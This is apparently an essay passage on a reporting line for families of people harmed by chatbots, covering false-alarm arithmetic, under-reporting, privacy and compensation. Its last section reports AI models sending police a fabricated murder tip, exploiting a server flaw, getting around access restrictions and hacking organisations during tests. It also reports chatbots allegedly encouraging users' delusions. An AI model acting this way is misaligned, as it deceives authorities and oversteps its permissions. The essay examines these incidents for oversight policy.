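### A hypothetical example of false alarms

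Suppose relatives flag 60% of the people a chatbot has harmed and 5% of the people it has not harmed. These numbers are invented. The table applies them to 10,000 chatbot users, first with one in ten harmed and then with one in 100.

| | One in ten harmed | One in 100 harmed |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct flags (60% of them) | 600 | 60 |
| People not harmed | 9,000 | 9,900 |
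| Wrong flags (5% of them) | 450 | 495 |
| All flags | 1,050 | 555 |
| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 11% |

In both columns, relatives flag 60% of the people who were harmed and 5% of those who were not. Most flags in the second column are wrong only because a much larger share of the people in it are unharmed. If p is the share of people harmed, the share of flags that are right is 0.6p ÷ (0.6p + 0.05(1 − p)). When p is 0.07%, fewer than one flag in 100 is right.

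That last figure does not apply to every call from a worried wife, because the relevant rate of harm is the rate among people in similar circumstances. Harm is rare among all users, but it must be much more common among people who have stopped sleeping and think they have made a great discovery with a chatbot.

Relatives may also be far more reluctant to report than the example assumes. *Patient and family activated escalation systems* (Déom, Welch and Vindrola-Padros, 2026), a review of 35 studies, found that hospital staff often expected family calls to overwhelm them, but this mostly did not happen. In March 2026 English families made 844 calls under Martha's Rule, in a health service with about 1.5 million admissions a month.

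A small number of calls does not mean the calls are accurate. Suppose relatives became more reluctant and flagged 6% of true cases instead of 60%, and 0.5% of other cases instead of 5%. Because both rates fell by the same proportion, the same share of flags would be correct, but relatives would now miss 94% of the people harmed. Few reports could mean that little harm is happening, or that hardly anyone is reporting it.

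The harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. An unnecessary hospital review takes up a nurse's or doctor's time. A mistaken report about a chatbot user might lead a stranger to read his private conversations or the police to visit his home.

### Reports that nobody makes

Even professionals with a duty to watch for harm usually fail to report it. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the drug reactions people had with those that were reported. In the typical study, 94% went unreported.

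Many relatives do not know they can report. Awareness of family-call schemes was low in 16 of the 35 studies that Déom and colleagues reviewed. Hospitals often relied on posters and leaflets, and staff who were short of time did not always explain the schemes.

Déom and colleagues found three studies in which staff held back information about the scheme because a family seemed stressed, the patient looked well, or they expected the family to misuse it. In one study, staff were less likely to tell families who did not speak English. Staff also worried that educated, confident families would use these schemes more than others. A hotline for AI harm could easily have the same problem, especially if it asked for exported chat files and a description in the official language.

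Some people have no relative who could report. More than a quarter of American households have only one person. Someone who lives alone can stop sleeping for a week without anyone noticing, and may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company. Hospitals found a similar gap when they restricted visiting hours, because nobody was there to call on the patient's behalf.

Other people have relatives who no longer see them. This is a particular problem with delusional spirals, because the user may cut off the family as the illness gets worse. Most of the relatives who wrote to the Human Line Project described isolation, but they must still have known enough about the person to write a report, so the most isolated people are probably missing from the data.

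A relative may also be the person's main problem. A woman who asks a chatbot how to leave a violent husband can't rely on him to report the bad advice it gives her. The user can also be a danger to the relative. ChatGPT allegedly encouraged the delusions of a man who then killed Suzanne Adams, his close relative.

Even a loving family cannot see some harms. A user might take bad financial advice from a chatbot and hide the loss, or become a little more dependent on it each month without any crisis. Relatives' reports will therefore overrepresent breakdowns and deaths relative to slow or private harms, and collecting more reports from relatives would not correct this.

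### Providers' estimates and the number of reports

OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis far exceed the number of reports. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of mania or psychosis and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, the second figure amounts to 1.2 million people a week.

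The Human Line Project has collected about 450 accounts of harm that someone blames on a chatbot. OpenAI counted 560,000 people with possible signs of mania or psychosis. Dividing the first number by the second doesn't show that people report fewer than one case in 1,000, because OpenAI counted people who showed signs of a crisis, whatever the cause. About one American adult in 20 has serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the US government's annual survey on drug use and health. A product with 800 million users was bound to have many such people among them, and it may have helped some of them.

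OpenAI's figure also covers a single week, whereas the stories accumulated over more than a year. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would not solve this, because it would count someone ill for three months about a dozen times. The project's stories also come from users of several chatbots, and some describe harms that don't fit OpenAI's categories, such as the end of a marriage.

OpenAI's estimate may also be wrong. As with the relatives in the example above, false alarms can make up much of the total when the problem is rare. If the detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors would amount to 0.05% of users, most of the estimated 0.07%. It could also miss people who are ill but write calmly. OpenAI warned that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations could make a large difference to the results.

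A better way to estimate the missing reports would be to compare two separate lists of cases. Suppose a support group knew of 400 people and psychiatric hospitals knew of 200, and 20 people were on both lists. The group would have found a tenth of the hospitals' cases. If it had also found a tenth of all cases, the total would be about 4,000. Epidemiologists use this method for diseases, but it assumes that being on one list makes nobody more or less likely to be on the other. If hospitals sent families to the support group, the overlap would be too large and the estimate too low. Matching names across the lists would also raise privacy problems.

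### Privacy and an adult's right to choose

An adult may believe that a chatbot is conscious, or prefer its company to other people's, without being ill. Many religious and political beliefs look just as strange to outsiders. A wife who is annoyed that her husband spends his evenings with a chatbot could describe the same late nights and secrecy as a wife whose husband is becoming manic. Parents might report an adult child as deluded when they only dislike how the child lives.

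Families have misused the power to call someone insane before. In 1860 Elizabeth Packard's husband, a minister in Illinois, sent her to a state asylum for three years after she openly disagreed with him about religion. State law let a husband commit his wife without the evidence of insanity it required for other people. In 1864 a jury took seven minutes to find her sane, and she later campaigned for laws that gave people a hearing before they could be committed.

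The law was flawed because it let a husband's word decide the matter. Reformers asked for independent evidence and did not try to stop relatives from raising concerns. Similarly, under Martha's Rule a family's call gets the patient a review, but an adult able to decide can still refuse treatment. If a relative's report about a chatbot led only to questions, a false or malicious report would do much less damage than the word of Packard's husband did.

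A relative's report could harm the person it describes. It would contain information about that person's mental health, which they had not agreed to share and might not know anyone had shared. A husband in a custody dispute could report his wife's use of a chatbot to create an official record of it. An abusive partner might also contact a provider hoping to find out what his victim had told the chatbot, or whether she was planning to leave.

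A provider or a support line could guard against this by listening to relatives without telling them anything, not even whether the person has an account. This would seem cruel to a frightened wife who only wants to know that her husband is safe. But it is probably worth it, because a controlling husband may ask the same question in the same words, and the person on the telephone can't reliably tell the two apart.

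The objection about autonomy is also much weaker when a report is about the product. The mother in Utah complained that ChatGPT was telling her son not to take his medication. An official could ask OpenAI why ChatGPT says such things and would not have to decide whether her son was deluded or stop him from using it. But someone would have to read his conversations to find out what ChatGPT had told him. If he is an adult and refuses, reading them should require a much better reason than his mother's dislike of his beliefs, such as immediate danger to someone's life.

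Respecting a person's choices is also harder when the product may have influenced those choices. A man who spends his savings because a chatbot has assured him that he has surpassed Einstein is making a choice based on false information. Some people who come out of a delusional spiral wish someone had stepped in earlier, while others never agree that anything was wrong. During the spiral, a relative cannot know which view the person will later take.

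### What reporting costs a family

Chieko Hiraoka received unsigned letters from her husband's fellow employees or their wives, according to North. The writers called her campaign selfish and warned that it could hurt the other workers. One told her to be grateful that the company had supported her for 28 years. Her own parents did not want to be associated with a public complaint, and her husband's parents did not support her either. In court, executives who had rarely socialised with her husband claimed that he had smoked and drunk too much.

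Another wife fell ill while pursuing her husband's claim. Her illness may have been unrelated, but Emiko Teranishi's case lasted more than ten years, and a fight that long could plausibly damage someone's health. Relatives who take on such a case may also have lost a wage and have children to look after.

Families of hospital patients worry about much smaller conflicts. Déom and colleagues found 31 studies that included patients' and families' views, and in 16 of them people described anxiety, powerlessness or frustration about speaking up. They feared seeming rude, burdening busy staff or provoking reprisals against the patient. Some staff did call certain families "problematic or demanding" and treat their concerns as complaints. These fears can keep people quiet even on wards where nobody would retaliate.

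A relative who reports a chatbot doesn't risk offending ward staff, but may lose the trust of the person they are trying to help. If a man thinks his family doesn't understand his discovery, learning that his wife has made a report could lead him to rely more on the chatbot. She then has to weigh a small chance that an official will act against a larger chance of an argument at home.

Lawsuits expose a family to much more scrutiny. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked Adam Raine's family for a list of the people who attended his memorial service, and any photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request harassment. A defendant is entitled to look for other explanations of a death, and friends at a memorial might know of some. But parents who are thinking of suing now have to consider that the company may want to question people who attended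 their child's memorial.

A settlement ends the dispute but may require the family to keep quiet. Their silence protects the company, and sometimes the family's privacy, but it keeps evidence from other families who could have used it. Chieko Hiraoka held out for a public apology, which other widows could then cite. Many families could not afford to wait as long as she did, and nobody should blame them for settling.

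## How a family reporting line for AI harm would work

A relative who reports harm from a chatbot today has to choose an office, save the evidence and follow up the case herself. A reporting line could take over much of this work. In order, it would need to:

1. have a trained person take the call
2. get urgent help if anyone is in danger
3. ask the provider to preserve its records
4. check the report against the chat log
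5. refer the case to a body that can demand the provider's data
6. reply to the person who reported
7. pool similar cases

The Karoshi Hotline's lawyers did most of this themselves and relied on the Labour Standards Office and the courts when an employer would not hand over its records. The staff of a line for AI harm could copy the lawyers' work fairly easily, but they would struggle to find an office that has to decide the case.

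### Taking the call

Most published designs for AI incident reporting could accommodate reports from relatives. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that reporting systems in other fields typically require businesses to report and allow the public to do so. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) recommend mandatory reports for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reports for lesser harms. They worry that broad or vague duties would discourage people from reporting or overwhelm the system with poor reports.

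*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says few researchers have worked on how to help volunteers who lack technical knowledge. It compares several reporting forms, some of which would baffle a relative. The European Commission's template asks for the product's number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. Another proposal asks for the technical documents that developers publish about their models.

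A caller can start with only what happened, when, which chatbot was involved, and how to reach her. She can mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, an approach Sidhu and colleagues mention. They also suggest leaving details that are hard to judge early, such as how many people a system has harmed, for a later report. In the European template, the first report gives a likely cause and the final report gives the definite one. This suits families, who usually have a theory they can't yet prove.

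The hotline's lawyers listened for facts that would matter to the Labour Standards Office. Someone who takes calls about chatbots would also need to know something about mental illness and avoid leading questions. Asking a frightened wife "What did you see on the screen?" is safer than asking "Did it tell him to stop taking his pills?"

The people running the line also have to decide who learns the caller's name. The AI Incident Database accepts anonymous reports (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025, *From Incidents to Insights*). But if a caller is anonymous, staff can't ring back with a question or ask the provider to find the right account. It would be better for staff to take the caller's name and keep it from the provider and the public. This won't always protect the caller's identity, because a provider asked about one man's account may guess that his wife called.

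### Urgent help

The call-taker should ask early whether anyone is in danger. The Karoshi Hotline was never an emergency service, and many of its early calls were about people who had already died. A call about AI harm may concern someone who is still at risk, such as a man in a delusional spiral who is using a chatbot while his wife is on the telephone.

In the United States, the call-taker could connect her to 988, the national crisis line, and stay on the line until someone answers, which is better than reading out the number. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* reports that many participants had repeated crises while messaging the chatbot, and concludes that showing users a crisis number may not be effective. It suggests that crisis workers could join the chat instead. That would need the provider's cooperation, and a user who believes the chatbot is alive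 might not believe that the crisis worker is human.

Urgent help can also destroy evidence. A wife may want to get rid of her husband's chatbot at once. The call-taker should tell her that removing the app from his phone normally leaves the chats in place, but deleting the account may erase them. If she has to choose, his safety comes before the chats.

This part of the line would often fail when someone is very ill but not in immediate danger. Emergency services can do little for an adult who is sleepless, deluded and cheerful, and a police visit might convince him that his family is against him.

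### Preserving the records

The hotline's lawyers sometimes delay asking for records because the employer might tamper with them. With a chatbot, delay is usually the greater risk, since the provider's routine deletion can destroy the logs. The line should write to the provider within a day or two, give the account and the dates, and ask it to store a copy of everything without reading it. That way, nobody will have looked at the man's conversations if the report is mistaken.

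An investigator needs the company's internal records as well as the chats. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to keep organisational records such as changes made after release, the safeguards they documented and who approved each decision. These could show whether a dangerous reply was a rare accident or the result of a choice the company made. They also warn that storing more user data is risky, because attackers can sometimes identify people even in records without names.

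A provider could ignore such a letter from a charity. In criminal and other government investigations, American agencies can require a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days while they seek a court order, and they can extend this by another 90 days. The rule may not cover every chatbot, and a relative can't invoke it, but lawmakers could give a similar power to a reporting line or the regulator behind it.

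A letter can't recover chats that nobody stored. If someone runs a freely available model on his own computer, no provider has a copy of his chats, and the only log may be on a laptop that his family can't unlock.

### Checking the chat log

The Hiraokas' lawyers could not compare the family's calendar with the time cards until after the claim. A checker with a full export of the chats could compare a wife's account with the chatbot's exact words the same day she called. Software like the Stanford team's could find the passages likely to be relevant for a person to read.

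Most callers would have less than that. The line could sort reports by their evidence: the caller's account alone, screenshots, or a complete export. Screenshots are useful, but they leave out what came before, and anyone can fake one. A report with no log should stay on file as unverified, because the wives who can't get into their husbands' accounts may be describing some of the worst cases. The checker may never be able to read the log unless the user agrees or a court orders it.

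### Referring the case

A karoshi claim went to an office that had to decide it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) found that civil-society groups accept reports of AI incidents, but governments and companies have no commitment to respond. More reporting has become compulsory since then, mostly for companies. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), compulsory reporting was still narrow and fragmented in May 2026, and most uses of AI worldwide fell outside any reporting scheme.

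Gailmard and colleagues point out that American agencies such as the FTC and the Food and Drug Administration can already act against unsafe or deceptive products, including ones that use AI. They have too few staff and too little money to do it often. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, while Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic. An investment isn't comparable with an annual budget, but a regulator will have fewer engineers than the company it is investigating.

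An overstretched office is more likely to act on a well-prepared case than on a pile of letters. The line's staff could send the office a short summary, the relevant pages of the log and a list of the records to demand. They could also send several cases about the same product together.

This would still leave the office free to do nothing. To give families what the Japanese claimants had, a law would have to set a deadline for deciding whether to investigate, require reasons for a refusal, and let the family appeal. Without these requirements, the referral is the step most likely to fail.

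### Replying to the relative

According to Yukawa and colleagues, karoshi lawyers who have filed a claim regularly ask the officer in charge about its progress, and they visit the office after a decision to hear the reasons. A family without a lawyer has to do this itself, as Chieko Hiraoka did every other month.

A line for AI harm could give each caller a case number. If a woman calls about her husband, for example, the line could tell her when it has referred the case, whether the office that received it has opened an investigation, and, if not, why. To protect his privacy, it should tell her nothing about his account. The reply will often disappoint her, so the call-taker should explain these limits during the first call. She may then still be willing to call back if he gets worse.

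### Pooling similar cases

The hotline's lawyers sorted their calls by illness and published the totals. A chatbot provider can change its product for hundreds of millions of people overnight, so a line for AI harm should also sort reports by product, version and date. It could then warn the provider and the regulator if similar reports began to arrive soon after an update.

A rise in reports can also mean that more people are using the product. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* recommends estimating exposure and harm separately for this reason. If reports rise from 100 to 150 a month while users rise from 600 million to 900 million, the rate per user hasn't changed. Providers have the usage figures, and the line would need them for each version of the product.

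The reporting line would also have to avoid counting the same case twice, since a mother, a doctor and later the patient might all report one breakdown. How to count harm that one model does to many people is also an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

Providers could fill some of the gaps. The Stanford researchers want them to share anonymised data on harmful events with independent researchers and health authorities, including borderline cases that nobody reported as harm. Borderline cases would help show which warning signs usually don't lead to harm.

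Whether to publicize a case is a separate decision. Yukawa and colleagues describe how lawyers weigh the family's wishes and privacy, and the risk of libel, when considering a press conference. A line for AI harm could publish its totals without asking anyone, but it should publish a family's story only with the family's permission and, if the affected person is alive, that person's permission too.

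### Who should run the line

Incident reporting can help an industry learn from mistakes or hold a company responsible for them. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim examined nine safety-critical American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found few systems that did both. People are reluctant to report their own mistakes to an agency that can fine them. American aviation solves this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run a voluntary reporting system for the regulator. NASA can promise anonymity and some legal protection.

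A family line has less reason than an aviation line to stay separate from regulators, because a wife who reports that a chatbot harmed her husband is not admitting any fault of her own and may want the regulator to fine the company. She may still worry about getting her husband into trouble, particularly if he has threatened someone.

**Lawyers** have the Japanese record in their favour. They owe loyalty to the client, must keep her secrets, and can use a lawsuit to get the provider's records. Damages can pay for much of their work. But they have to choose cases they can win, and a wife whose husband is alive and content may have no case.

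A regulator can demand records without waiting for a lawsuit, and can order changes that protect people who never called. Its budget doesn't depend on one founder's savings. Wei and Heim cite evidence that public reports to regulators have made products safer, especially when the regulator can take enforcement action. However, regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, and a new government can change their priorities.

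Another kind of public body could collect the reports instead. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto (2025) asks Congress to create a voluntary national hub. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours an investigative board for significant AI incidents. Such a board could study a pattern across fifty families' reports, but would be unlikely to investigate one family's case.

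**A nonprofit** can help people who have no legal claim and don't trust officials. Callers to the Human Line Project can talk to others who have been through the same thing, which is probably what many of them want first. A nonprofit is also cheap to start. The project received roughly one story a day in its first 15 months, which a few trained people could handle, although a well-advertised line would get more calls. However, a nonprofit can only ask a provider for records and cannot require it to hand them over.

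**The provider** could act fastest. It can find the account, check its safety flags and change a dangerous behaviour the same day. Wei and Heim found that not all developers have a channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what harm occurred. In China, a 2023 regulation requires generative AI services to give users a way to report problems. But a provider that runs the line would be judging its own product, and the caller might later sue it.

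| Operator | Would families trust it? | Legal power | Independence from the provider | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | Usually, once they take the case | Strong after a lawsuit begins | High, though they gain from suing | High per case, partly paid from damages |
| Regulator | Varies with the family's view of government | Strong | Fairly high, but exposed to politics | High, paid by taxpayers or a levy |
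| Nonprofit | High, especially if former users run it | None | High, unless providers fund it | Low, but funding is uncertain |
| Provider | Low after a serious harm | None needed for its own records | None | Paid by the provider |

A nonprofit with lawyers on call would be the best choice to answer calls, provided a regulator had to decide the cases the nonprofit referred to it. Japan's arrangement is similar. The AI provider should still staff a desk for urgent warnings and requests to preserve records.

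One telephone number won't reach everyone. Wei and Heim describe a large network of reporters for pesticides that includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and hospitals. Psychiatric ward staff who ask new patients about chatbots would find people whose families never thought to call.

### What would stand in for recognition

The Labour Standards Office had to decide each claim because the family was asking for money from an insurance scheme that paid regardless of fault. Chatbot users have no such scheme. A family can sue, but it needs a valid legal claim as well as proof that the chatbot contributed to the harm, and most cases will probably settle without a ruling on either.

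Governments could create a compensation fund like the one the United States has had for vaccine injuries since 1988, which is paid for by a tax on each dose. The US programme uses a table of injuries and time limits. For example, if someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of certain vaccines, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it unless there is evidence of another cause. Parents can claim for a child, and the representatives of someone who has died can claim for the estate.

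A chatbot fund would not be very hard to finance. OpenAI reports more than 900 million weekly users, according to Mills Rodrigo. A levy of ten cents per user per year would raise $90 million, enough for 900 payments of $100,000.

The criteria would be much harder to write. Japan's rules for mental illness suggest a starting point:

- a doctor has diagnosed a condition on an official list
- the chat log shows that the chatbot repeatedly endorsed the person's delusions, or encouraged self-harm, before the condition began or got worse
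- other causes do not fully explain what happened

It is not clear what would replace the overtime thresholds. Officials can count hours of work, and large studies link long hours to strokes and heart disease. Hours of chatting are just as easy to count, but a limit of 100 hours a month would include many healthy people and miss someone a chatbot harmed in one night. Heavy use may also be a symptom of illness rather than a cause. Some of the Stanford team's 28 categories describe what the chatbot wrote, which is more relevant than hours of use, but nobody knows how many endorsements of a delusion would make someone ill.

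The office would also need a rule for missing records. If a provider lost logs after being asked to preserve them, the office could presume that the logs supported the family's account. This would give providers a strong reason to keep them.

A cheaper substitute for compensation would be a finding with no payment attached. If an official body found that a chatbot had probably contributed to a death, the provider would have to answer in public and hand over its records. Because no payment depended on the finding, the body could accept weaker proof than a compensation fund would. It might begin with the clearest cases, such as a complete log in which a chatbot tells someone to stop taking a prescribed drug. Like Japan's ministry, it would then need to widen its criteria over time.

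### Incidents that no relative would notice

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police ask the public for information. The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

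The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. They learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October and then found it in the site's records. The recipient had the whole message for more than eleven weeks without recognising it as an AI incident, and nothing in the wording would have revealed that it was one. The victim's relatives had even less chance of noticing. If detectives had followed the false lead, the family might have heard only that there was a new witness.

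The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. If that date is right, the company took 72 days to notice the incident and another nine to tell the police, so checking its logs sooner would have saved more time than writing to the police sooner once it found the tip.

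The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders would struggle to check its account.

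Families can't see failures inside a laboratory either. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during tests. It found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). No relative could have reported them, because no user was involved. To find such failures, providers need to search their logs, outside evaluators need access to those logs, and website owners need to know where to report strange activity.

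AI agents could also send false reports to the family line. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that they may become good at writing convincing ones, and that attackers could use them to distract regulators from real incidents. Trying to call back would have exposed the Philadelphia tip, because it came with no phone number. But a line that threw out every report without contact details would also lose the report from the wife who is afraid to leave her name. It could instead keep such reports on file and act only if a second report matches.
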